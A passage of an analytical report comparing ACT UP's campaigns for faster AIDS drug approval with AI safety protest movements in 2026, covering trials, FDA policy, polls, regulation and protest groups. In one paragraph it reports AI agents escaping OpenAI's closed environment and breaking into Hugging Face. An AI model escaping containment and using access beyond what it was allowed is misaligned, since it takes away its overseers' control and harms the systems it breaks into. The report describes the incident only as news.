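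Voters rarely decided AIDS policy directly. In November 1988 Californians voted about two to one against a proposition that would have made doctors report people with HIV to health officials, but approved another that let courts order HIV tests for people accused of sex crimes. Doctors and public health officials had campaigned against the reporting proposition, so moderates could win over voters on a measure that threatened public health. Both votes came a year before Stop the Church, so they can't be used to judge how much that protest hurt moderate groups.

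New York's schools are the closest thing to a test of how the protest affected its own demand. In February 1991, 14 months after Stop the Church, the city's board of education voted 4 to 3 to let high schools give condoms to students who asked for them. The cardinal opposed the plan, and ACT UP's youth committee had campaigned for it. But the program was proposed by a new schools chancellor, Joseph Fernandez, who had taken office in January 1990. The borough presidents and the mayor appointed the board's members, who were therefore less exposed to voters than city council members.

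But they were not completely protected. Parents organized against the condom program and a curriculum that mentioned gay families, and in 1993 the board voted not to renew Fernandez's contract. That December a state appeals court ruled that schools could not give students condoms without parental consent. Anger from parents and churches had weakened the policy, but most of it was about sex education and would probably have existed even if no protesters had entered the cathedral.

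## What the victories were worth to patients

By the end of 1992, ACT UP and its allies had won earlier access to experimental drugs, but access helps patients only if the drugs work. The first two drugs patients got this way, ddI and ddC, had modest benefits, and AZT did less for people without symptoms than researchers had announced. Much stronger drugs arrived in late 1995 and early 1996, and yearly AIDS deaths in the United States fell by about two thirds between 1995 and 1998. By then, some of the activists who had fought for faster approval had come to think the FDA was asking for too little proof.

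### ddI and ddC

The FDA approved ddI in October 1991 because it raised patients' CD4 counts. Harrington (2001), in *Ten Texts on Saquinavir*, calls the rise unimpressive. A healthy person has more than 800 CD4 cells per cubic millimeter of blood. Among patients who had already taken AZT, those who switched to ddI gained about 15 in eight weeks, while the counts of those who stayed on AZT kept falling.

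A year later, researchers reported that the switch also kept people healthier. According to The Pink Sheet's *Bristol-Myers Squibb's Videx (ddI) Receives Expanded Indication But Is Still Second-Line Therapy*, 94 of the 298 patients (32 percent) on the recommended dose of ddI died or developed a new AIDS illness, compared with 125 of the 304 (41 percent) who stayed on AZT. ddI could damage nerves and, in rare cases, cause a fatal inflammation of the pancreas.

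About 16,000 people took ddI through the early-access program, and Harrington thinks at least some of them must have benefited. He also argues that a much larger trial would have produced an answer in six months and made the program unnecessary. He may be right about the speed, but the trial could have assigned patients to AZT, so it could not have replaced the program for people who could not tolerate that drug or were getting worse on it.

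The evidence for ddC was weaker. Its manufacturer, the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche, refused patients early access until just before the FDA's hearing in April 1992. Thousands bought it on an underground market instead, in pills that the FDA found contained anything from none of the drug to ten times the recommended dose. Harrington sat on the FDA's advisory committee as the patients' representative. He saw no evidence that ddC was safe and effective, but most of the activists who had debated it the night before wanted it, so he voted to approve it in combination with AZT. The FDA approved the combination in June, on condition that Roche confirm the benefit.

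*Combination and monotherapy with zidovudine and zalcitabine in patients with advanced HIV* (Fischl, Stanley et al., 1995) reports a trial of 1,001 patients who had taken AZT for at least six months. The researchers randomly assigned them to stay on AZT, switch to ddC or take both. After a year, 70 percent of the AZT group, 67 percent of the ddC group and 73 percent of the combination group had neither died nor become sicker, differences that chance could easily explain.

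In September 1993 the FDA's advisers voted 7 to 2 to recommend withdrawing approval of the combination, according to The Pink Sheet's *Roche's Hivid (ddC) Is Equivalent to ddI as Monotherapy*. They also voted 11 to 1 to approve ddC alone for patients who could not tolerate AZT or were getting worse on it, because another trial had found it at least as good as ddI. Two thirds of the patients in that trial had become sicker whichever drug they took, according to the National Library of Medicine. David Barr, who now represented GMHC, objected that the FDA had lowered its standard for ddI and should not do so again.

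The advisers probably underrated the combination. *Zidovudine, didanosine, and zalcitabine in the treatment of HIV infection* (HIV Trialists' Collaborative Group, 1999) pooled six trials with 7,700 participants. (The title uses the generic names of AZT, ddI and ddC.) After three years, 59 percent of those on AZT alone were alive, compared with 63 percent of those on AZT and ddC and 68 percent of those on AZT and ddI. Adding ddC cut the death rate by 13 percent, and adding ddI cut it by 28 percent. Fischl's trial had been too small to detect an effect as modest as ddC's. The activists who wanted ddC were right that it helped, though they had poor evidence at the time.

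### The Concorde trial

In August 1989, American researchers announced that AZT helped people with few or no symptoms. *Concorde* (Concorde Coordinating Committee, 1994) describes a longer trial that British, Irish and French researchers had already begun.

Between October 1988 and October 1991, the researchers enrolled 1,749 people who had HIV but no symptoms. They randomly assigned 877 to start AZT immediately and 872 to take a placebo and start AZT only when they fell ill. After the American announcement, the researchers let doctors prescribe AZT to participants whose CD4 counts stayed below 500. Participants were in the trial for a median of 3.3 years.

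After three years, 92 percent of the immediate group and 94 percent of the deferred group were alive, a difference that could be due to chance. In both groups, 18 percent had developed AIDS or died. By the third month, however, the median CD4 count had risen by 20 cells in the immediate group and fallen by 9 in the deferred group, and the gap lasted for up to three years. AZT had therefore improved CD4 counts, the surrogate marker the FDA used to approve ddI, without improving survival.

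The two groups' treatment was very different. Before becoming ill, people in the immediate group spent 81 percent of the time on AZT, compared with 16 percent in the deferred group. Still, 418 people in the deferred group took AZT at some point, which could have hidden a benefit of starting early. The HIV Trialists' Collaborative Group later pooled nine trials of this kind, with 7,722 participants. Immediate AZT halved the rate of illness and death in the first year, but the advantage then disappeared. After six years, 64 percent of the immediate group and 65 percent of the deferred group were alive.

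This helps explain the American results, because researchers had stopped one of the main trials early, while the temporary benefit was still visible. The 1989 price cut helped people without symptoms less than either ACT UP or Burroughs Wellcome believed at the time.

### Why some activists changed their minds

The first Concorde results came out in April 1993, and Fischl presented her findings on ddC in June. By then Harrington had left ACT UP for TAG. He and several colleagues concluded that companies were using the new rules to sell drugs that nobody knew how to use. Roche had promised studies to confirm that ddC worked, but Harrington says it never carried them out. His former partner died of AIDS in early 1994, and Harrington writes that he no longer felt like going along with the majority.

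In May 1994 Gregg Gonsalves, also of TAG, sat on the FDA panel that reviewed another drug, d4T, and refused to vote for accelerated approval. In Harrington's account, the baffled chair asked an FDA official whether evidence was required, was told it was not, and then asked whether it was allowed. The FDA approved the drug anyway. At a meeting with the agency that July, Gonsalves presented an analysis of 16 trials in which changes in CD4 counts had predicted a drug's benefit only half the time.

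### The fight over saquinavir

Roche's next AIDS drug, saquinavir, was a protease inhibitor. AZT, ddI and ddC all block the same enzyme, which HIV uses to copy itself, while protease inhibitors block a different one that the virus needs to produce infectious particles.

In May 1994 researchers released the results of a 24-week trial with 302 patients. Among those who took saquinavir with AZT and ddC, 63 percent saw their CD4 count rise by at least 25 cells or 25 percent, compared with 33 percent of those who took only the two older drugs. But only about 100 patients had taken all three, and the trial was too small to show whether they lived longer. Roche prepared to apply for accelerated approval of saquinavir.

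In its *Letter to David Kessler, US FDA* (1994), Treatment Action Group urged the commissioner not to invite an application for saquinavir yet. Members of GMHC, the AIDS Action Council and AIDS Action Baltimore also signed. The group argued that researchers had tested the drug on too few people for too short a time, and that Roche's planned follow-up trials were too small. It also argued that if the FDA approved saquinavir anyway, researchers would be ethically obliged to test later protease inhibitors against it without knowing whether it worked.

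TAG proposed a "large, simple trial". Anyone with HIV and a CD4 count below 500 could join, and would get saquinavir or a placebo while taking whatever older drugs they wanted. Patients whose counts were below 50, or who had run out of other treatments, would be guaranteed saquinavir. Peter Staley wrote in POZ that the trial would need about 18,000 participants.

Staley explained that earlier trials had mostly been large enough to detect only a drug at least 50 percent better than AZT. Researchers had hoped for a large improvement, but the drugs they had might offer only smaller ones. Smaller improvements do take much larger trials to detect. If a quarter of patients on the older drugs die or become sicker within a year, a trial needs about 200 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a drug that halves this rate, but about 2,650 in each group if the drug reduces it by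 15 percent.

Martin Delaney of Project Inform led the opposition. POZ's *TAG, ACT UP in Hot Fax War* reports that he wanted the FDA to approve protease inhibitors as quickly as possible, even if nobody really knew how effective they were. Jeff Getty, of a San Francisco ACT UP chapter, said he had expected to have one of the drugs in his medicine cabinet by November. An unsigned leaflet at an ACT UP meeting in New York called TAG's members a "genocidal, patriarchal elite".

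The FDA held a public meeting in September. A Los Angeles doctor said his patients were being "protected to death", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Debate Renewed Over Fast Approval for AIDS Drugs* (1994). Delaney agreed that trials should produce better data, but he thought TAG should have raised that issue separately, without putting accelerated approval in doubt.

TAG's members replied that they supported accelerated approval and wanted companies to do what they had agreed to in return. Staley also argued that early approval mostly helped well-informed patients like him. He wrote that patients in the public clinics of New York, Newark and Miami took AZT until they could no longer tolerate it or died, because most doctors would not bother with newer drugs that had no proven benefit. This was TAG's best argument, since it concerned most patients. But Time reported that the proposed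 trial would last two to five years, and some participants in the placebo group would have died before the results came in.

More than 50 organizations defended accelerated approval, and the FDA kept it. Roche rejected the 18,000-person trial but enlarged one of its planned trials from 1,800 participants to 3,300, partly in response to TAG and other critics. It also reduced another from 1,200 to about 900, which Harrington considered far too small. POZ reported that the rival groups later reconciled and signed a joint petition asking Roche to give patients the drug before approval.

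Harrington says that TAG helped keep saquinavir off the market in 1994. But according to Staley's article, FDA officials told TAG that they had already warned Roche it was applying too soon, so TAG probably wasn't responsible for the delay.

Whether the delay helped patients is also uncertain. POZ's *Protease Inhibited* reports that the body absorbed no more than 4 percent of saquinavir, and that in one study half the people who took it in a combination developed resistant virus within a year. Harrington argues that if the FDA had approved it in 1994, thousands of patients would have developed resistance to the stronger protease inhibitors that followed. But in late 1995, most experts thought both sides in the dispute over this kind of resistance were guessing.

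Steve Visscher, a New Yorker who had tried every older drug, started taking saquinavir with two other drugs that August through a Roche program. Within months, his blood had almost no virus. He told POZ that if he had needed to wait for the later drugs, "I could be dead". Early access could save a patient like him but harm someone healthy enough to wait a year.

### The protease inhibitors arrive

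The FDA approved three protease inhibitors in just over three months. The table combines FDA announcements (1995, 1996) with reports by BioWorld and Harrington.

| Drug and company | Approved | Length of FDA review | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saquinavir (Roche) | 7 December 1995 | 97 days | CD4 counts |
| Ritonavir (Abbott) | 1 March 1996 | 72 days | Illness and death |
| Indinavir (Merck) | 13 March 1996 | 42 days | Surrogate markers |

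Ritonavir received full approval because Abbott could show that the drug kept people alive. In Abbott's trial, 13 percent of patients on ritonavir died or developed a new AIDS illness, compared with 27 percent on a placebo, according to BioWorld. Harrington says TAG had designed the study. Patients could also take any of the older drugs, as in the trial TAG proposed for saquinavir.

The ritonavir trial supports both sides of the 1994 dispute. Abbott measured illness and death, as TAG wanted, and still reached the market before Merck, which had only surrogate-marker data. But Abbott did not need 18,000 participants to prove that ritonavir worked, because it was the kind of highly effective drug that Staley had told activists not to count on.

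AIDS deaths fell from 49,351 in 1995 to 36,792 in 1996, 21,222 in 1997 and 17,047 in 1998, according to CancerNetwork's *Rate of Decline in AIDS Deaths Falls by More Than Half*. The new drugs were the main reason, but the decline started too early for them to explain all of it. An estimated 22,000 people died in the first half of 1996, down from 24,900 in the same period of 1995, although the two stronger protease inhibitors had been on sale only since March. In the Los Angeles Times' *AIDS Death Rate in U.S. Declines For First Time*, many local health officials credit the Ryan White program, which had made treatment easier to get. The moderate AIDS groups had lobbied for it.

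*Combination antiretroviral therapy and recent declines in AIDS incidence and mortality* gives more direct evidence for the drugs. Researchers followed 622 men with known dates of infection. The men's risk of death in 1996, when combination therapy came into wide use, was 55 percent lower than in the comparison period, after accounting for how long they had been infected. The true reduction could plausibly have been anywhere from 5 to 79 percent.

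Many patients still had trouble getting the drugs. Saquinavir cost $5,800 a year wholesale, and many state programs for people who could not afford AIDS drugs had no money for protease inhibitors. In *AIDS Activists Pave the Way* (Highleyman, 2021), Gonsalves recalls that many activists did not focus on poorer countries until an international conference in South Africa in 2000.

### How much activists contributed

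Drug companies, not activists, invented the protease inhibitors. According to a reference article by EBSCO, several companies had already developed drugs against renin, a similar enzyme in the human body, and redirected that work toward HIV after the drugs disappointed. Roche reported saquinavir in late 1990, and Merck announced indinavir in March 1991. Their chemists had to make hundreds of complex compounds to find one that worked, and they relied on years of publicly funded research on the virus.

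The activists contributed later, when companies tested the drugs and applied for approval. Activists had helped establish that the FDA could approve an AIDS drug based on a surrogate marker, which brought saquinavir and indinavir to market sooner. They also helped improve the trials of saquinavir and ritonavir, which gave doctors better information about how to use those drugs.

The short reviews are harder to credit to activists. Before ACT UP's first demonstration, the FDA had already reviewed AZT in less than four months. Fast reviews were also an easy decision by 1996, when officials had strong evidence and tens of thousands of patients were dying every year.

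TAG also helped change how the NIH planned its research. Each of the agency's institutes ran its own AIDS programs, and in 1992 Gonsalves and Harrington published a critique calling for stronger central coordination. In June 1993 Congress gave the NIH's Office of AIDS Research the power to plan and budget for all the programs. The same law required the NIH to include women and minorities in clinical research, as ACT UP had demanded for AIDS trials, although women's health advocates had campaigned for this too. The reorganization may have improved later research, but it came too late to explain the protease inhibitors, since Roche and Merck were already testing theirs in patients.

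California Healthline's *HIV/AIDS* cites an estimate that about 16,000 people were alive who would have died in 1997 if the death rate had stayed the same. The estimate measures the effect of better treatment, regardless of who was responsible for it.

Even a small gain in speed would matter. If the entire decline in deaths between 1995 and 1998 had started a month later, roughly 2,700 more people would have died by the end of 1998. To estimate how many lives ACT UP saved, we would need to know how many months sooner the drugs arrived because of activists. We can't work that out from the timing of the approvals, so any estimate would be a guess.

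### What later patient groups learned

Gonsalves has since become a Yale epidemiologist and a critic of groups that cite ACT UP when they ask the FDA for weaker standards. He argued in The Nation in 2023 that these groups remember the demand for access but forget that activists soon demanded proof as well. He writes that one of the great regrets of his life is that the slogan "the FDA is killing us" gave opponents of regulation the emotional appeal they had lacked.

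Gonsalves's main target was the Promising Pathways Act, a bill that would let companies sell drugs on even less evidence than accelerated approval requires. Companies would have up to eight years to provide more evidence, and could use patient registries instead of controlled trials. He argues that permission to sell a drug is the only incentive the FDA can offer a company to finish its trials. He prefers large early-access programs before approval, like the one for ddI, alongside bigger trials that admit more kinds of patients.

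The bill's supporters argue that patients do not have time to wait for such trials, and the AIDS drugs are some of the best evidence for this. Later trials found that ddI and ddC prolonged life when taken with AZT, and Harrington reports that even saquinavir did so in combination with an older drug. Patients who had waited for proof would have missed those benefits, and some would have died.

But AIDS was unusually well suited to early approval. So many patients fell ill or died within a year or two that researchers could soon tell whether a drug helped, and federally funded trials could provide answers even when a company did not. With a slower disease, patients may take an expensive drug for many years before anyone knows whether it works.

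The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows the risk. In 2021 the FDA gave it accelerated approval because it removed a protein called amyloid from patients' brains, although the agency's advisers had found little evidence that patients benefited. The Alzheimer's Association had supported the drug, which Gonsalves calls "a sorry tale". The manufacturer abandoned it in 2024.

Accelerated approval survived the controversy with stricter conditions. A law of December 2022 allows the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug, and makes it easier to withdraw approval if the company does not finish the trial or the drug fails. In draft guidance issued in January 2025, the agency said it would generally expect the company to have begun enrolling patients. *Position Paper on Accelerated Approval for INVIRASE Brand Saquinavir* (Harrington, 1995) lists a very similar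 condition that TAG had set in September 1994, when many other activists accused the group of trying to destroy accelerated approval.

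## Whether AI risk is an ignored issue in late 2026

When ACT UP began, AIDS was a leading news story and federal spending on it was rising fast, but many Americans shunned people who had it. AI risk in late 2026 looks different in all three respects. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, yet in July hardly any named AI as the country's main problem. The European Union and some states have passed binding rules, while the federal government mostly relies on companies' promises. Activists who warn of catastrophe face ridicule, but nothing close to the rejection that people with AIDS faced.

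### What Americans worry about

In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64 percent of Americans said AI is developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Seven in ten oppose the construction of an AI data center in their area, including 48 percent who strongly oppose it, according to Gallup results published in May (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose from 20 to 27 percent in a year.

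In each of these polls, the interviewer raised the subject, but people rarely bring it up themselves. From 1 to 19 July 2026, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults by telephone what they thought was the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list of answers. Fewer than 1 percent gave an answer that Gallup classed as "advancement of computers/technology", while 28 percent named the government or poor leadership and 12 percent named immigration. Technology had reached 1 percent only once since January. Gallup finished these interviews before the alarming AI news of August and September, so the share may have risen since.

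Gallup's categories could miss some concern about AI, because a person who fears losing a job to a chatbot might answer "jobs". Such answers can't add much to the count, since only 1 percent named unemployment or jobs in July. In December 1985, before alarm about AIDS peaked, 8 percent named AIDS in a similar poll.

AI was not among voters' top concerns before the November 2026 midterm elections. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest. A candidate could therefore know that most voters wanted AI development to slow down and still expect few of them to base their vote on it.

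These polls are also weak evidence of concern about catastrophic risk. Someone can think AI is developing too fast because of electricity bills, cheating in schools or layoffs. Joseph Miller, who runs the British branch of the campaign group PauseAI, handed out leaflets at a London underground station in 2026 and found that people mostly wanted to talk about declining thinking skills in schools and sloppy work in offices. He heard more about AI "killing everyone" from young people. Catastrophic risk, which concerns AI safety activists most, can therefore be no more salient than AI as a whole, and AI's salience was low in July by the unprompted measure.

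### Attention after the summer's incidents

Two events in 2026 brought the more extreme risks to a wider audience. In July, a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the closed environment in which OpenAI was running them and broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and warned that superintelligent AI, which would surpass human abilities, could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) credits these events, along with warnings from other insiders, with bringing fears of losing control of AI to national attention. AI researchers in the San Francisco area had been discussing these fears for years.

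PauseAI, a confederation of campaign groups in 17 countries, gained volunteers after both events. According to a Guardian article from early October, which the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva reposted, sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident. They reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, nearly 14 times the rate before the incident.

The most likely explanation for the second increase is that Coxon's resignation alarmed people and PauseAI gave them something to join. PauseAI's demonstrations in London, Paris and Berlin that same week could have contributed, but the group was reacting to the resignation. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes a volunteer, Laiba Rehman, who helped organize an emergency protest after Coxon quit. Before ACT UP existed, AIDS coverage had also jumped because of events such as Rock Hudson's illness in 1985.

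The figures presumably come from PauseAI itself, and they count everyone who offered to help, whether or not they later did. Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global, says many existing volunteers also decided to give much more of their time. Concern about AI's local effects may draw more supporters than concern about extinction. A Scottish conservation charity that opposes data centers told the Guardian that its supporter list had grown from 400 to 4,000.

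### Binding rules, promises and refusals

Budgets were a fair measure of how much priority governments gave AIDS, because patients needed research and care that cost money. Most AI safety activists want governments to restrain companies, so rules are a better measure of the priority given to AI risk.

The European Union has the broadest binding rules. Its AI Act of 2024 includes requirements for transparency and for "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. AI safety advocates working inside regulatory bodies had championed both, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (late 2025). The act lets the European Commission fine the makers of general-purpose models from August 2026. But the EU has postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus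 on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties mainly concern uses such as hiring, so the delay matters less for catastrophic risk than it might seem.

US states have acted on AI before Congress. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, requires them to register from November 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). An official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The inquiry may or may not lead to enforcement.

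President Trump has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty. The Guardian noted that the companies were among those asking for federal and international rules.

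Trump also rescinded President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which had required some transparency from AI developers. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Transformer reports that a network of political funds called Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favored the AI industry and oppose those who did not. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

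The main change since October is the election of a Democratic-led Congress, which meets in 2027. Africanews' *US* (2026), a report from late November, predicts that Anthropic will face tougher scrutiny from the new Congress. Committees can hold hearings and demand documents without Trump's agreement, but a law would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. The election therefore makes oversight more likely than regulation.

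None of these steps requires a company to pause development of a more powerful model, which is what many of the activists want. Still, "ignored" describes the issue poorly. The president has held a signing ceremony on it, and federal officials know the argument for strict regulation but have mostly rejected it. In the 1980s, Congress repeatedly approved more money for AIDS than Reagan requested, whereas the strongest binding action on AI has come from outside the federal government.

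### The protest groups

The activists disagree about breaking the law. PauseAI, founded in 2023, forbids its members to do anything illegal. Fournes told the Guardian that direct action was "extremely counterproductive". He expected the public to react against it and AI companies to use it to portray the whole movement as criminal.

Two people who met through PauseAI started Stop AI because they wanted to use tactics that PauseAI prohibited. Morgan (2026) reports in the magazine UnHerd that Stop AI's members have blocked entrances to offices and chained doors shut. They want a permanent international ban on AI that matches or surpasses human abilities. In August 2026, Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters. She was probably the first anti-AI protester jailed for direct action, according to the Guardian.

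Pull the Plug, a British group with about 300 members, also favors direct action. Its founders are a former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. An anonymous AI industry worker helps fund it. In the autumn, members interrupted a technology dinner in London, unfurled a banner and posted a video of it on Instagram. The group wants citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how companies develop AI.

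On 28 February, Pull the Plug and PauseAI led a march in London past the offices of several AI companies. PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI and demanded that the companies' chief executives publicly support a pause. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* found that the marchers had different motives. Some feared extinction, but others talked about data centers' water use or companies that copied artists' work. One speaker hardly mentioned AI and focused on the power of large technology companies.

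In San Francisco, Stop the AI Race has organized the main marches. Michaël Trazzi, one of its organizers, claimed that its March demonstration was the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Futurism put the turnout at nearly 200. The group marched again in July, and the Los Angeles Times' *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs* (2026) reports that it then planned to stand outside Anthropic every day until the company met its demands. The group wants companies to pause the training of new models and governments to sign an international treaty. One participant, Hunter Glenn, had lost his job as a copywriter soon after his employer adopted AI tools, but said he worried more about the threat to civilization.

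A broader organization, Irreplaceable, appeared in August. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders founded it to press Congress for legislation. It called a national walkout on 20 October, which KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered in San Francisco. A month later, protesters gathered in New York and San Francisco on the day Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Elbadil's *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم* (2026) reports several arrests in New York, while IT之家's *要求遏制 AI 发展脚步* cites reports of arrests in San Francisco, so there may have been arrests in both cities.

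| Date in 2026 | Protest | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | March past AI companies' offices in London | About 300 at its peak, or 500 over the day by Pull the Plug's count | Transformer |
| March | March to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Futurism |
| July | March to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in San Francisco | Hundreds | Los Angeles Times |
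| 20 October | Walkout in 50 US cities and campuses | About two dozen outside OpenAI in San Francisco | KQED |
| 19 November | Protests at Anthropic's stock market debut | About 30 in New York and 90 in San Francisco | Elbadil |

The rise in sign-ups did not produce larger crowds in San Francisco, where the October and November protests were smaller than the July march, although the walkout spread its supporters over many places. Different groups also organized these events, so the figures do not show whether PauseAI's new volunteers turned up. Even the largest of these marches was much smaller than ACT UP's 1988 protest at the FDA, which drew at least a thousand people.

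Some activists have tried protests that need only one or two people. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic. Several publications covered it, but the company did not respond. Elliot Callender, 22, began another hunger strike outside the same building in late November 2026. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reported that 2 December was the tenth day of his strike. Earlier that year he had spent more than a month demonstrating outside OpenAI.

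Callender is protesting against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable versions of themselves. He wants Anthropic to stop using it, lobby for an AI treaty between two governments (presumably the United States and China) and warn its users directly about the danger. He has also urged Californians to ask their governor for a legislative session on the subject. He told Tom's Hardware (*Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*) that it would be "bad press" for Anthropic if he had to continue his hunger strike for more than 40 days. A second person joined him within the first week.

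Pho notes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. This need not mean that they doubt their own warnings, since someone very frightened of a catastrophe can still think, as Fournes does, that illegal protest would make it harder to prevent. Rehman, the PauseAI volunteer, thinks AI could wipe out humanity within two years. She has put her astrophysics degree on hold and told Huck that she cries about the threat a few times a week.

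### Ridicule and stigma

Critics often call people who expect AI to cause a disaster "doomers", which implies that they are gloomy by temperament and that their arguments need no answer. Some allies also fear embarrassment. The writer Anton Leicht, who opposes building a mass movement for AI safety, warned that such a movement would link reasonable organizations with "perceived crackpot protesters", according to Transformer. Morgan reports that people in AI safety had long been cautious about public campaigning because they worried about not being taken seriously.

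Stop AI has changed its message partly for this reason. Its members once carried a banner that read "AI Will Kill Us All". Matthew Hall, a leader elected in late 2025, moved the group away from talking only about extinction because he thought people who got too scared would "shut down".

News coverage is less scornful than the word "doomer" suggests. Tom's Hardware called Callender "gung-ho" and joked about the executives he hoped to persuade, but it also explained his demands and the main objection to them, that other companies or countries would carry on. Marketplace's headline gently mocked a picnic about the end of civilization, but the article quoted the guests at length. Huck was openly sympathetic. There is little beyond anecdote to show how the public sees the activists. Miller said his leafleting in London was the easiest his group had ever done, with someone stopping to talk every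 few minutes. A video of a Pull the Plug member interrupting an AI conference received 153,000 likes on Instagram, though people who liked it may not support the protest's demands.

The activists' central warning also comes from the people they are protesting against. In 2023 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind acknowledged that AI posed a risk of extinction comparable to pandemics or nuclear war. Before selling its shares in 2026, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "existential risks to humanity", according to the Guardian. Anyone who mocks the protesters for taking this danger seriously has to explain why the companies say they take it seriously. A critic can still accuse the executives of exaggerating to make their products sound powerful, or argue that a pause would be the wrong remedy.

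This ridicule has little in common with the stigma of AIDS. Many Americans in the late 1980s would have let employers dismiss people with the disease, and some would have isolated them from society. There is no sign of similar demands against AI activists. They can also stop campaigning, while people with AIDS could not get rid of the disease. Several activists gave up good prospects for the cause. Miller suspended a doctorate at Oxford, and Matthew Khoriaty, a guest at the San Francisco picnic, turned down an Amazon job paying nearly $200,000 for an AI safety fellowship that paid a third as much. But most of them still have more choices than someone whose landlord or family had thrown him out for being ill.

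The comparison is closer in one respect, because both kinds of contempt can give officials an excuse not to listen. Officials could dismiss AIDS patients as people who had brought the disease on themselves, and they can dismiss AI activists as people who have watched too many films. The second excuse is easier to overcome with evidence. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, gave activists an incident to point to, though it was far from a catastrophe.

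Violence could create a more serious stigma. In April 2026 an attacker threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Another attacker fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis politician to protest data center plans. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement, told Fortune (2026) that predictions of imminent extinction could radicalize anxious young followers even without a call for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned in the same article against confusing violent groups with those that want regulation or a pause. By October he was expecting anti-AI violence to become more common, and said unmet demands for accountability could draw more people to it.

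PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned violence in November 2025, after an alleged threat by a Stop AI activist led OpenAI to lock down its offices. The public may not distinguish between the groups as carefully as Lubrano does. If more attacks follow, officials and voters could come to fear peaceful activists, which would harm the activists more than being laughed at.

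## Which conditions of ACT UP's success AI safety activists share

Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison of ACT UP with AI safety activism. Writers looking for precedents for AI protests usually pick campaigns against a technology, such as nuclear power or genetically modified crops. Those campaigns asked governments to restrict a technology, as most AI safety activists do, while ACT UP mostly asked them to release drugs sooner. ACT UP is still worth testing as a precedent because it was small, its members mastered a technical subject, and it had sympathizers inside the institutions it protested.

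### Other precedents for AI protest

*Efficacy of AI Activism*, an essay by someone who had joined several AI protests, guesses how much protest raised the probability of the outcome in each of six earlier campaigns. The guesses include 30 to 50 percentage points for Europe's moratorium on new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, 10 to 30 for Germany's exit from nuclear power, and 1 to 15 for Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons. The writer spent two to five hours reading about each case, and revised the essay after a reader pointed out that the first version overstated the influence of protest by assuming that an outcome was certain once protests had taken place.

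*Go Mobilize*, by the same writer, drew on 70 to 80 hours of work on the campaign against GM crops and a survey of six historians. European protesters had beaten a rich industry without large crowds. Several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved, and all the major supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products between March 1998 and the spring of 1999. But Green parties sat in some of those governments, and each country could set its own rules. *Go Mobilize* concluded that a pause in AI development would be hard to win soon, mainly because activists lacked political allies.

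In June 2025 the research group Social Change Lab wrote in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* that a movement needs grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a clear story, resources and a political opening. It thought AI had produced only scattered grievances and no trigger event. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was something like a trigger event, and more people volunteered afterwards.

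### Seven conditions compared

The table compares ACT UP's situation with that of AI safety activists in late 2026.

| Condition | ACT UP | AI safety activists | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People already dying could speak for themselves | Many members had HIV or AIDS | Some people have lost work or suffered abuse through AI, but the feared catastrophe has no victims yet | No |
| One agency could grant the demands | The FDA could grant many of them under existing law | A company or a state can grant some, but a halt needs several governments | For smaller demands |
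| Powerful allies wanted the same change | Free-market conservatives wanted faster approval, and Fauci came to support parallel track | Many AI company employees want the means to slow down, but the president prefers voluntary promises | Partly |
| The demand gave its target something to gain | Faster access could help companies sell drugs | Restraint would cost companies sales and investment | Rarely |
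| Activists had expertise that officials lacked | Members knew what patients would accept in a trial | Some activists know more than legislators, but seldom more than the companies | Partly |
| People could check the results within a few years | Drug trials gave answers in one to three years | People can check tests and incidents, but not a catastrophe that never happened | For smaller demands |
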